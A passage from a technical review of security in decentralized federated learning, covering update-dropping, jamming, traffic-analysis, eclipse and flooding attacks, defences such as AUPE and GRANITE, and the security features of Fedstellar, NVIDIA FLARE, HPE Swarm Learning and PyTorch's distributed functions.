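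With encryption, the attacker could see which clients took part in a round, but not what they sent. The attacker also had a copy of the shared model, which every participant receives. From this information, the attacker estimated which clients contributed most to the chosen category, then dropped the updates of five of them. In some tests, five malicious clients also sent harmful updates. The table shows the model's final accuracy on the chosen category:

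| | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% |
| Dropped updates | 17% | 22% |
| Dropped updates and malicious clients | 0% | 0% |
| Dropped updates, with the server's defence | 96% | 97% |
| Dropped updates and malicious clients, with the defence and clipping | 94% | 95% |

Severi and colleagues highlight a fall to 17%, which they measured without encryption, but encryption made little difference. Signatures would not have helped either, because the dropped updates never reached the server and the malicious clients were genuine participants.

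The attack is hard to notice from the model's overall accuracy because the targeted category makes up only a fourteenth of the test articles. With encryption, overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. The damage depends heavily on which clients the attacker drops. In a 200-round test on another category, dropping five well-chosen clients reduced accuracy from 53% to 6%, while dropping five random clients left it at 54%.

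The attack did much less harm when 100 clients learned to recognise handwritten digits. With encryption, dropping ten chosen clients lowered accuracy on the digit 0 only from 80% to 76%. The attacker had more trouble finding the relevant clients in this task, correctly identifying about five of the 15 on average after 30 rounds, compared with ten in the article task.

Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could watch only 20 of 60 clients. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 44% of its original value, for example from 55% to 31%. The researchers varied how likely the watched clients were to have relevant data, and the attack worked better when more of them did.

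To defend against this, the server estimates which clients help most with the category and picks them twice as often. It can estimate this better than the attacker because it sees individual updates. Accuracy was higher than before the attack because the model saw more examples of a rare category, so the method can help even when nobody is attacking. The defence needs clipping to withstand malicious clients. Without clipping, accuracy in the combined attack was 5%.

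Secure aggregation removes the server's advantage, because the server can see no more than the attacker can. The defence still restored accuracy to 96% when the attacker only dropped updates. Under the combined attack on the digit 1, accuracy with the defence and clipping reached 84%, compared with 94% when the server could see each update.

### Blocking links between peers

Without a server, an attacker usually has to block more links to silence a participant. A peer with 24 neighbours sends its updates over 24 links, while a client in a system with a server sends them to one place. Any neighbour that receives an update also passes on some of the information in it. This protection is weak in a ring or if all of a peer's links run through the same Wi-Fi network.

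The attacker also loses useful information, because someone who joins the training sees only their neighbours' models. In a 2023 talk about the work of Severi and colleagues, co-author Nita-Rotaru said that splitting a network is difficult and detectable, and that the attacker must keep interfering because training continues over many rounds.

The defence is harder to transfer. A peer could give more weight to neighbours that help it with a rare category, but it cannot get help from peers it has no link to, and the neighbours it favours might be malicious.

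Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, tested the effect of blocking links between peers. Twenty peers at random locations learned to tell two types of radio signal apart, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The attacker blocked about a quarter of the links, either anywhere in the network or only within range of two jammers, which are transmitters that drown out other signals. In some tests, the attacker concentrated on poorly connected peers.

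| Attack | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the worst peer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Random links anywhere | 94.8% | 54.7% |
| Chosen links anywhere | 89.7% | 54.7% |
| Two jammers, random attack | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Two jammers, targeted attack | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| All links blocked | 72.0% | 50.0% |

Much of the damage doesn't show in the average. Blocking random links barely changed the average but left at least one peer with a nearly useless model. The two well-placed jammers did almost as much harm as blocking every link. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the jammers' ability to block a link in only one direction, which let them cut off more incoming messages for the same effort.

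Results from small networks are less consistent. In a line of five peers, blocking two random links reduced average accuracy to 71.7%, while blocking two chosen links reduced it only to 78.3%. Choosing which links to block therefore does not always make an attack stronger. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest imitating jamming by dropping messages or forcing timeouts in each round, which would let operators test their own network before using it.

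### What traffic patterns reveal

Encryption hides the parameters in an update but not the update's size, so an attacker can still estimate how many parameters it contains. The attacker can also estimate how long the peer spends training from the time between updates.

In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used patterns in encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to identify the type of model that three computers were training. They distinguished convolutional networks, often used for images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. The F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms, was at least 98% when the classifier had seen all the model types before. When the test included unfamiliar types, the score was about 91% for convolutional networks and 88% for recurrent ones.

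A later study, *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), shows that an observer can identify a model's type without seeing individual data packets. 5G base stations announce, without encryption, which device may send or receive data and how much. *FLINT* used these announcements to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the type behind most language models) with an F1 score of 93%. The timing of successive updates mattered as well as their size, because small models of different types can have similar numbers of parameters.

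Both studies used a server, but a peer that trains and sends updates in rounds would produce similar patterns. Neither study shows that the classifier can recognise the model type independently of the data. In *FLARE*, the recurrent networks trained on sequences and the convolutional ones mostly on images, so the type of data may have contributed to the differences. In an open training network, anyone can join and receive a model, so the model type may not be secret anyway. An observer could learn more from who exchanges updates with whom, since this reveals which peers keep the network connected.

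*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey, recommends padding messages to a uniform size and randomising when devices send them. If one peer sends 10 MB updates and another sends 45 MB, padding both to 45 MB hides the difference but makes the first peer send 4.5 times as much data. Peers that train the same model already send updates of the same size, so padding only hides that size from outsiders. Random delays make rounds longer, and peers would have to send dummy messages to hide when they are inactive. The survey also recommends adding noise to the updates, but this doesn't change their size or timing.

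### Eclipse attacks

In an eclipse attack, the attacker controls every peer the victim is in contact with. The attacker can decide everything the victim learns from others, even if the victim checks every certificate and signature. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) cites an eclipse attack on Bitcoin, in which attackers can show the victim a false version of the transaction record.

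Peers that change partners are especially exposed because they build their contact lists, called views, from names they receive from each other. Malicious peers can flood this exchange with one another's names. Honest peers then contact the malicious peers more often, receive more of their names in return, and pass some of those names on.

Authenticated discovery prevents part of this. If every peer signs a record of its address and shows a certificate from the network's authority, an attacker cannot invent members or redirect A's contacts to a false address. But a malicious member can still answer a request for contacts with only the genuine records of its accomplices. If the authority has let one attacker join under many identities (a Sybil attack), the records for those identities will also be valid.

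A peer can also insist on diverse neighbours, for example by accepting only one from each internet provider or organisation. An attacker with a hundred machines in one data centre would then get at most one place. Diverse routes also make it harder for someone who controls a single router to block all the peer's links. However, honest peers that share a provider, such as phones on the same mobile network, must compete for the same place.

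More neighbours help too, as long as the peer chooses them fairly. If 20% of peers are malicious and a peer picks ten neighbours independently at random, all ten will be malicious about once in ten million picks. If an attacker floods the peer's contact list until 68% of the contacts are malicious, all ten will be malicious about 2% of the time.

### Peer sampling that resists flooding

BRAHMS, an older sampling protocol that Mukam and colleagues build on, protects against flooding in several ways. It assumes a limit on how often peers can announce themselves, and a peer stops updating its view in any round when it receives more announcements than expected. Each peer also balances the names announced to it against those it requests from others, and fills part of its view from a long-term sample.

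The peer chooses each contact in its long-term sample by applying a secretly seeded hash function to the names it hears and keeping the one with the smallest hash. Announcing the same name repeatedly does not help an attacker, because the name's hash stays the same. Once the peer has heard of every other peer, a malicious peer is as likely to be in the sample as an honest one.

The rest of the view comes directly from recent messages, so flooding can still distort it. According to Mukam and colleagues, malicious peers making up 24% of the network filled 71% of honest peers' views in BRAHMS. Their protocol, AUPE, counts how often each name has appeared. It accepts a name into its pool of candidates with a probability equal to the lowest count of any name divided by that name's count. If the rarest name has appeared ten times, a name that has appeared 100 times has a 10% chance of being accepted.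 In simulations with 10,000 peers, 26% of them malicious, this kept the malicious share of views close to 26%. Peers running attested software can also pool their counts to spot flooding sooner.

Old counts can hide new flooding, however. In *Hopper*, Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026) simulated 1,000 peers with 20 contacts each. The malicious 20% behaved normally for 10,000 rounds before they started flooding. Their share of AUPE's views jumped to about 68% and remained above 20% for the next 10,000 rounds. The expected ratio between a malicious and an honest peer's count is roughly:

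$$\frac{c + \gamma\lambda\Delta}{c + \lambda\Delta}$$

Here $c$ is the count before the attack, $\lambda$ is how often an honest name appears per round, $\gamma$ is how many times as often a malicious name appears, and $\Delta$ is the number of rounds since the attack began. With $c = 10{,}000$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 10$, the ratio after 100 rounds is 11,000 / 10,100, or about 1.09. AUPE therefore treats the two names almost equally, although the malicious one now appears ten times as often.

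Hopper reduces old counts from time to time so that recent behaviour matters more, and in the simulations it recovered faster than the earlier protocols. Trusted peers can again pool their information, but an attacker may be able to identify them if there are many.

### Flooding during gossip learning

Neither AUPE nor Hopper was designed specifically for training models. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRANITE* that training has stricter needs than passing on messages, which only have to arrive eventually. A short period with too many malicious neighbours can ruin a model, and the damage then spreads to other peers.

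In GRANITE, each peer stores every name it has ever received and chooses its contacts from that whole history, so an attacker cannot push out honest names by flooding. If a peer knows $C$ honest peers and, in the worst case, all $B$ malicious ones, the expected malicious share of its contacts is $B/(B+C)$. In a network of 300 peers with 90 malicious ones, this share is 68% for a new peer that knows 42 honest peers and falls to 30% once it knows all 210.

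The peer also filters updates more strictly while this estimate is high. With 20 neighbours and an estimated malicious share of 10%, the expected number of malicious neighbours is two, but the peer sets its filter for 12 so that the chance of facing more is at most 0.1%. This limit is higher than necessary if each neighbour is independently malicious with a probability of 10%. A limit of seven would then meet the target, and the peer would lose less honest information.

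Belal and colleagues tested GRANITE on handwritten digits and shopping records with 300 peers, each with 20 neighbours. Malicious peers flooded the sampling protocol and sent harmful models. With 30% malicious peers, training failed under BASALT, an earlier flood-resistant protocol, even when each peer discarded all but one of its neighbours' models. After 40 rounds, about 60% of honest peers could no longer be reached from all the others. GRANITE generally came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, although one of its two main filters did noticeably worse in one test with shopping records.

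These results matter because robust methods for peers usually need dense networks, as *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes. For 300 peers, 30% of them malicious, Belal and colleagues calculate that the theory behind one of their filters would require more than 180 neighbours per peer, nine times as many as GRANITE used.

GRANITE makes the generous assumptions that peers know how many members are malicious, or at least an upper limit, that nobody can create extra identities, and that each newcomer starts with at least one honest contact. The tests covered only attacks meant to ruin accuracy, so they do not show whether a backdoor planted in the early rounds, when malicious contacts are most common, would disappear later.

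Other sampling protocols try to expel malicious peers instead of limiting their influence. Mukam and colleagues mention two, SPS and SecureCyclon, which collect proof of misbehaviour that other peers can check. Signed updates make similar proof possible in training.

### Different updates for different neighbours

A member can sign and send different updates to different neighbours in the same round. This is called equivocation, and Belal and colleagues consider attackers who can do it. Suppose A sends B the value 0.5 for a parameter and sends C the value 1.5. Both signatures are valid, and neither neighbour can see the other's value. Their models move apart, although the exchange was meant to bring them together. Equivocation also undermines defences such as ARGUS, in which neighbours compare what they find in an update, because the comparison relies on everyone having received the same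 update.

A peer A can still equivocate by sending its neighbours B and C different signed updates for the same run and round. If B and C compare messages, A's signatures on the two updates prove the equivocation. Any other peer can check both signatures without trusting B or C.

This proof works only if the rules require A to send everyone the same update. An honest peer would break such a rule if it compressed its update more strongly for slow links, or if it crashed after sending an update, restarted from a backup and trained again on different random batches. Peers can prevent the second case by saving each update before sending it and resending the saved copy after a restart.

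Two conflicting signatures also do not show who made them, because a thief may have used A's key. Other peers should stop accepting the key whether A or a thief signed, but A may deserve a new one if the old one was stolen.

### The cost of comparing updates

Neighbours can compare updates from A by exchanging only the headers, if A puts a hash of the update in each header and signs the header. If A instead signs a single hash of the header and the update together, nobody can check which round the signature belongs to without the full update.

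Suppose a header with its hash takes up 100 bytes. Adding an ML-DSA-44 signature brings each record to 2,520 bytes. If every peer has 24 neighbours and forwards each neighbour's record to that neighbour's 23 other neighbours, it sends 552 records per round, or about 1.4 MB. This is negligible next to the 48 GB of updates it receives if each model is 2 GB. But for the small vehicle model that Salehi and colleagues compressed to one bit per parameter, 24 signed updates take up only about 208 KB, so the forwarded records would take up almost seven times as much data as the updates.

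Random checks use less bandwidth. If each peer checks each neighbour's record with just one of that neighbour's other neighbours, chosen at random, it sends 24 records, or about 60 KB. Suppose A sends C a different update from the one it sends everyone else, and five of A's 23 other neighbours are accomplices who will show C a matching record. C has a 22% chance of picking an accomplice in one round, but only about a 1% chance of picking one in three rounds in a row.

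C must know who A's other neighbours are and be able to reach them. This is easy in a fixed network but harder when partners change every round. Peers could send their records to everyone instead, but in a network of 10,000 peers, each would receive at least 25 MB of records per round. They can avoid this traffic by leaving the comparison to a smaller group, like the full nodes in Taherpour and Wang's system.

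Peers also have to decide when to compare updates. Comparing before averaging lets them keep conflicting updates out of their models, but every round takes longer, and an attacker on a link can delay it further by dropping records. Comparing after averaging makes training faster, but peers can then only exclude A from later rounds. Neither method helps an eclipsed peer, because the attacker controls every peer it can reach.

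## What protection do working systems use, and what does it cost?

Martínez Beltrán and colleagues built a security module for Fedstellar, a platform for decentralized federated learning. The module encrypts updates, checks who may join, and keeps changing the peers' partners and network addresses. The researchers measured how much the module slowed the machines and how well the models still learned.

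### How the Fedstellar module works

To join the training, a peer sends its credentials to a controller over an encrypted connection. The controller checks them and returns an access token, which contains the peer's identity and permissions. The peer presents this token whenever it communicates with others. Tokens expire, so the peer must periodically authenticate again. The controller also issues certificates, distributes the peers' public keys and renews them on a schedule.

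Peers encrypt their updates with AES and use RSA to send each other the AES keys. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues chose AES partly because it is fast enough for small devices.

Unlike an ordinary certificate authority, the controller has to stay reachable throughout training. If it is unreachable for longer than a token lasts, peers can no longer renew their access.

Any peer that receives peer A's token could copy it and pose as A, unless the other peers also check that the sender holds A's private key, as mutual TLS does.

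### Changing partners and addresses

Moving target defence means regularly changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. The Fedstellar module does this in two ways.

In each round, a peer picks its neighbours at random from all the participants. An attacker who surrounds a peer with accomplices in one round therefore loses control of it in the next, unless the attacker controls most of the network.

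Choosing partners at random helps against eclipse attacks but gives a malicious member more victims, because every peer eventually meets every malicious member. If one of 50 peers is malicious and each peer picks five others at random per round, a peer's chance of picking the malicious one is about 10% in a single round but 96% over 30 rounds. In a fixed network, most peers would never exchange updates with it directly.

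The module picks neighbours with Python's standard random-number library. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues describe the choices as unpredictable, but Python's documentation warns against using this library for security, because someone who has seen enough of its output can predict the rest. Python has a separate library for secure random choices.

Peers also switch to a new IP address and port from a pool of available ones. (A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine.) Before switching, a peer sends its neighbours an encrypted notice with the new details, so the network doesn't need a central directory of addresses.

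Moving a peer to a new address and notifying its neighbours can thwart an outsider who has recorded the old address. It does little against someone who controls the peer's Wi-Fi network or router, who can see the traffic move to the new address. Malicious neighbours also receive the notice. If the notice gets lost, honest neighbours keep sending to the old address, which another machine may take over, so peers still have to check certificates after every switch.

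Address switching is easiest on a private network, where one operator controls a range of addresses. A phone or home computer usually can't choose its own public address.

### The measured cost

Martínez Beltrán and colleagues tested the module on eight small computers, five Raspberry Pi 4s and three Rock64s, connected in a random network. They also ran 50 simulated peers in containers (isolated software environments), each limited to the computing power and memory of one of the small computers. Both sets of peers trained LeNet5, a small image model, for an hour on MNIST's handwritten digits.

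The researchers compared encryption alone, and encryption with moving target defence, against a baseline without protection. The table shows averages per peer:

| | Baseline | Encryption | Encryption and moving target defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, 8 devices | 97% | 94% | 92.5% |
| F1 score, 50 containers | 98.9% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Processor use, 8 devices | 54.4% | 60.7% | 63% |
| Processor use, 50 containers | 62.4% | 66.1% | 68% |
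| Memory use, 8 devices | 32% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Memory use, 50 containers | 27% | 29.5% | 31% |
| Network traffic, 8 devices | 110.1 MB | 185.1 MB | 226 MB |
| Network traffic, 50 containers | 429.9 MB | 448.4 MB | 480.8 MB |

The full module had a small effect on the eight devices' network connections. It reduced the data rate from 92 to 85 megabits per second, increased the delay from 61 to 64 milliseconds, and raised the share of lost packets from 0.2% to 1.1%.

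The traffic figures are harder to explain. Encryption increased traffic by 68% on the eight devices but by only 4% in the containers, although the peers encrypted the same model with the same method. LeNet5 usually has about 60,000 parameters, which take up about 240 KB. Encrypting a message of this size with AES and attaching a typical RSA-encrypted key adds about 300 bytes, or roughly 0.1%.

Encoding the encrypted data as text, as some programs do, would add about a third to its size. That would explain only half of the increase on the devices, and it should have caused a similar increase in the containers. Extra control messages don't explain much either, because the share of control overhead, the network traffic used to manage security, rose only from 3.5% to 4.7% on the devices. Repeated transmissions or the simulated attack may have caused the rest, but the published figures don't show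 whether they did.

The cause matters when estimating the overhead for a larger model. In an earlier example, a peer received 24 updates totaling 48 GB per round. A 68% increase would add about 33 GB, while 300 extra bytes per update would add about 7 KB. The Fedstellar figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting the overhead of encryption in other networks.

Encryption's effect on processor use is also uncertain. Average use rose by 6.3 percentage points when the devices used encryption, but the measurements varied by about 7 or 8 points around their averages. Over an hour, 6.3% of a single processor core is 227 seconds. AES would take only about 19 seconds to process 185 MB, even at a slow 10 MB per second. RSA takes more time per key, but ordinary variation or other work may account for much of the difference.

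### Why the models did worse

Encryption does not change what a model learns from an update, because after decryption the receiver has exactly the parameters the sender had. The lower F1 scores must therefore have an indirect cause.

Martínez Beltrán and colleagues think the security methods occasionally delayed the processing and sending of data. Peers that spend longer on each update complete fewer rounds in an hour, so their models have less time to improve. Fewer rounds should also have reduced traffic, but traffic rose. A count of completed rounds would help test this explanation.

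Changing partners is not an obvious cause either, since it slightly improved accuracy over a fixed random network in the experiments by de Vos and colleagues. Switching addresses may have interrupted some exchanges, which would fit the higher packet loss.

The attack is another possible cause, because the baseline ran without one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the protection from any damage the attack still caused. The attack targeted one of 50 peers, so completely ruining only that peer's model would have lowered the average F1 score by at most 2 points. With encryption, the average fell by 3.4 points, so either the damage spread to other peers or something else contributed.

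Running every configuration with and without the attack would separate these effects. It would also show how much the attack harms unprotected peers, which the published comparison leaves out.

### What the simulated attack can show

The tests used an eclipse attack, in which attacking nodes redirected the target's traffic to cut it off from the other peers, then took over its connections and simulated data theft. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues did not run a separate man-in-the-middle attack. They argue that stopping an eclipse attack requires so many different defences that a system that can do so is likely to stop the other threats too.

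This argument has some merit, since the researchers' attack included taking over connections. But they report no figure for how often the attack succeeded or how many messages the attackers read or changed. They judge the module mainly by the F1 score, which would stay at 97% even if an attacker copied every update in the network.

The score may not reveal a successful eclipse attack either, because a peer that learns alone can still become fairly good at recognising handwritten digits, and its result hardly affects the average across 50 peers. A direct test of protection against interception would count how many altered, replayed or wrongly certified messages the peers accept.

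The paper also claims more privacy than the methods can provide. It lists communication patterns as protected by encryption, but anyone on the path can still count the messages. With moving target defence, it also lists activity periods as protected, but new addresses do not hide the timing of messages from someone who watches a peer's own connection.

### Whether peers would notice an altered update

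Martínez Beltrán and colleagues describe the encryption without mentioning a signature on the updates or specifying the AES mode.

AES processes 16 bytes at a time, so its mode determines how it handles longer messages and whether the receiver can detect changes. In counter mode, changing an encrypted bit changes the same bit of the decrypted message without warning the receiver. Galois/counter mode adds a message authentication code, so the receiver rejects the altered message. PyCryptodome, the library Fedstellar uses, offers both modes.

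Protection against alteration therefore depends on a setting that the account does not specify. Even with an authentication code, anyone can encrypt a new AES key with peer B's public RSA key and send it to B, so B needs a signature from A or an authenticated connection to A to reject a forgery.

Fedstellar is now called NEBULA, according to the project's description. *NEBULA* (Martínez Beltrán, Bovet and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that can train with or without a server. A controller still registers the participants, distributes the first model and sets up the training.

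This short paper describes how NEBULA can filter updates with Krum, limit the size of gradients and give each peer a reputation based on how consistent its updates are. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues planned to demonstrate these defences by having some clients mislabel their data or send harmful models while a dashboard showed the effect. These methods limit bad updates from accepted peers, but they do not establish who sent an update. The paper does not discuss encryption, certificates or signatures, so it is unclear whether NEBULA kept the earlier module.

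### NVIDIA FLARE

NVIDIA FLARE (NVFlare) normally uses a server to train models. Its connections use mutual TLS by default. According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, operators can also choose TLS in which only the server proves its identity, or unencrypted connections. The unencrypted option is for a server behind a secure proxy, which receives the clients' encrypted traffic and passes it on.

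Such a proxy can read and alter everything it decrypts. NVIDIA therefore requires that messages stay secret and unchanged along the whole path, but leaves operators to arrange this. A network that uses FLARE can still have an unprotected link between the proxy and the server.

FLARE also checks every message that passes through the server. When a client logs in, the server gives it a token and a signature, which the client attaches to each later message along with its name. The server creates the signature before the client has trained anything, so the signature cannot cover the parameters that the client sends later. If someone altered the parameters but left the name, token and signature in place, this check would not detect the change. Mutual TLS would detect it on a direct connection.

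NVIDIA replaced Python's pickle format with its own, called FOBS, to prevent messages from running hidden code. A receiving machine loads only data types that the software has registered in advance.

FLARE can also let clients exchange models without showing them to the server. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.4.0* describes how the sender encrypts a message with AES-256 and uses the public key from the receiver's certificate. If two clients have no direct connection, the server relays the message but cannot decrypt it. The release notes do not specify whether the sender also signs the message.

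This protection assumes that the server cannot create false certificates. If the server's operator also runs the certificate authority, they could give a client a false key for its partner and read the models. Participants who distrust the server need someone else to run the authority.

NVIDIA's *Client Controlled Workflows* explains that the server also schedules each training job, sends it to the clients, starts it and monitors its progress. Jobs can contain custom code, so a malicious server might obtain models without intercepting them if it could get clients to run code that leaks them. Each client site can restrict which jobs it runs, and NVIDIA states that the server cannot override these local rules. The sites have to set and enforce rules strict enough to block such code.

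By default, the server aborts a job if a client fails to report its status for 90 seconds, so one broken connection can stop the training for everyone. This is reasonable when a few hospitals train together and all of them must take part, but it would work badly for a large network of phones.

In the version of peer-to-peer training that NVIDIA calls swarm learning, a randomly chosen client collects and averages everyone's results in each round. That client sees all the individual updates, as a server would. The other clients must trust the average it returns, because encrypting the updates does not ensure that the client averages them correctly.

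The default settings also let this client proceed after receiving one result and waiting ten seconds for more. If the other results arrive later, a single client's update could determine the new model. For large models, NVIDIA suggests waiting between 120 and 300 seconds. It also suggests requiring two results in a run with three clients. Those settings also make it harder for an attacker to exclude updates by delaying them, but they slow rounds when a client has failed.

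### HPE Swarm Learning

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) uses the name Swarm Learning for a separate system. HPE now offers this system only as a community edition and has announced version 2.2.0 of it.

According to the description of Swarm Learning version 1.2.0, certificates secure communication among all the components, and the software does not start without them. Operators can create the certificates themselves or use other software. Requiring certificates is safer than relying on operators to switch protection on, but the protection still depends on who issues the certificates.

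The system also runs a blockchain, a shared ledger that gives all the machines a consistent record of the training. The ledger contains only metadata, such as progress, and not the models. A hash of each model in the ledger would help a peer detect an altered model, but the description does not mention one. Using a blockchain therefore does not by itself mean that anyone has checked the updates.

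In the system HPE describes, one peer becomes the leader at set points in training, collects the other peers' models and merges them. As in NVIDIA's version, the other peers have to trust this leader with their individual models and trust it to merge them correctly.

The leader uses a weighted average by default. HPE's *Frequently asked questions* also describes two kinds of median, which are less sensitive to extreme values. HPE recommends them for complex models and uneven data, not as a defence against attackers. The medians could still limit the effect of some harmful updates, but only if the leader is honest.

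The network also depends on some central components. It typically has one licence server, and one node has to start first and set up the blockchain. In version 2.0.0, HPE reduced the dependence on that node by letting several nodes maintain the blockchain, so training can continue if the first node fails.

Swarm Learning tolerates missing peers better than FLARE does with its default settings. Training continues without a disconnected peer's data as long as a minimum number of peers can communicate. If too few remain, training pauses until enough return, indefinitely if necessary.

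Running the ledger requires additional software on the participants' machines. HPE recommends starting with up to four training nodes for each blockchain node, although it has tested 16. At the four-to-one ratio, a network of 20 training nodes would start with five blockchain nodes.

Certificates also require maintenance. When Swarm Learning's certificates expire, its components can no longer reach the blockchain nodes. The certificates in NVIDIA FLARE's start-up kits expire after 360 days. In either system, an operator who forgets to renew certificates can interrupt training.

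### Identities from several organisations

HPE's Swarm Learning can also get certificates from SPIRE, software that issues identities to programs. When several organisations train together, HPE recommends that each run its own SPIRE server. The servers then exchange the public information the organisations need to check each other's certificates.

Each SPIRE server issues identities to programs in its own organisation, so twenty hospitals can recognise one another without giving a single authority control over all their identities. An intruder who takes over one hospital's server can impersonate that hospital's programs, but should not be able to create an identity in another hospital's name. By contrast, the failure of one certificate authority, DigiNotar, affected websites that had never used it.

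The hospitals still have to exchange the first keys over a trustworthy channel and agree on who may take part. Each hospital also has to run and protect another server.

SPIRE checks a program before giving it an identity, a step called attestation. In HPE's set-up, the check can use a label or setting from the command that started the program's container. Someone who controls the machine could start a different program with the same label. This kind of attestation helps an organisation assign identities to its own software, but it does not give other organisations hardware-signed evidence of what that software does.

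ODELIA, a medical AI project that uses Swarm Learning, adds a virtual private network (VPN). According to ODELIA's *Security*, the VPN encrypts the connections between participants' devices. A VPN can keep outsiders away from the training software, including any parts that have security flaws. It does not stop one member from attacking another, so each peer still needs its own identity within the VPN.

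### Defaults and remaining coordinators

P2PFL and tools built on libp2p train models without a central server. P2PFL uses mutual TLS because each node both opens and answers connections, and a certificate on only one side would let impostors connect. Applications that use libp2p need their own rules for which identifiers may join.

The table compares these systems with the others. A signature in the fourth column would have to cover the update itself and stay with it when another peer forwards it:

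| System | Identity check | Encryption | Sender's signature on the update | Remaining coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedstellar module | Certificates and tokens (optional) | AES and RSA (optional) | Unclear | Controller admits peers and renews keys |
| NEBULA | Registration with the controller | Not covered in the 2025 paper | Not covered in the 2025 paper | Controller sets up the training |
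| NVIDIA FLARE | Mutual TLS by default, one-way TLS optional | On by default, can be switched off | Not stated for peer messages | Server deploys, starts and monitors jobs |
| HPE Swarm Learning | Certificates required | Certificates secure the connections | Not stated | Licence server, and a leader that merges models |
| P2PFL | Mutual TLS | Part of TLS | Not provided by TLS | None in training, but operators distribute certificates |
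| Tools built on libp2p | Identifiers derived from keys | Part of the secure connection | Depends on the application | Depends on how the application admits members |

Most of these systems protect connections but leave other software to verify the origin of stored or forwarded updates. This may be enough for peers that always connect directly. Where a relay or a temporary leader handles updates, operators would have to add signatures themselves. As the earlier comparison of signature sizes shows, signatures would add little to the size of an update except for the smallest models, but someone would have to write and maintain the code that creates and checks them.

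Most working systems also keep a coordinator. Its power depends heavily on its tasks, which range from issuing keys to deploying the training program. A coordinator that only issues certificates can admit an impostor, while one that deploys the program may be able to read a participant's data directly.

### PyTorch's warning

Developers can also build a peer-to-peer training system from general tools. PyTorch, for example, includes functions for training a model across several machines, but these functions were designed for use between trusted machines, such as those in one company's data centre.

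The security policy shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 warns against using PyTorch's distributed functions on untrusted networks. To keep these functions fast, PyTorch's developers left out encryption and any check of who may connect. The functions accept connections from anywhere and carry out the work they receive. As a result, according to the policy, anyone with access to the network can run any code with the permissions of the person who started PyTorch.

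The danger is the same as with a malicious model file, but the attacker does not have to send a model, so a robust averaging rule would not help.

PyTorch's restrictions on loading pickle files do not solve this problem either, because some of its distributed functions are designed to let one machine run code on another. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a way to run code through one of these functions in PyTorch 2.4.1 and earlier. Several parties dispute that this is a flaw, because the function works as intended. Operators therefore cannot expect a PyTorch update to make such functions safe on the open internet.

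A firewall or a VPN can restrict access to machines that belong to the training group. That may be enough when one company controls all the rented machines on the network. If 20 hospitals joined the same VPN and used these functions directly, an intruder at one hospital could run code at the other 19. Hospitals that don't trust each other that much need software between PyTorch and the network to authenticate each peer and accept only model parameters.
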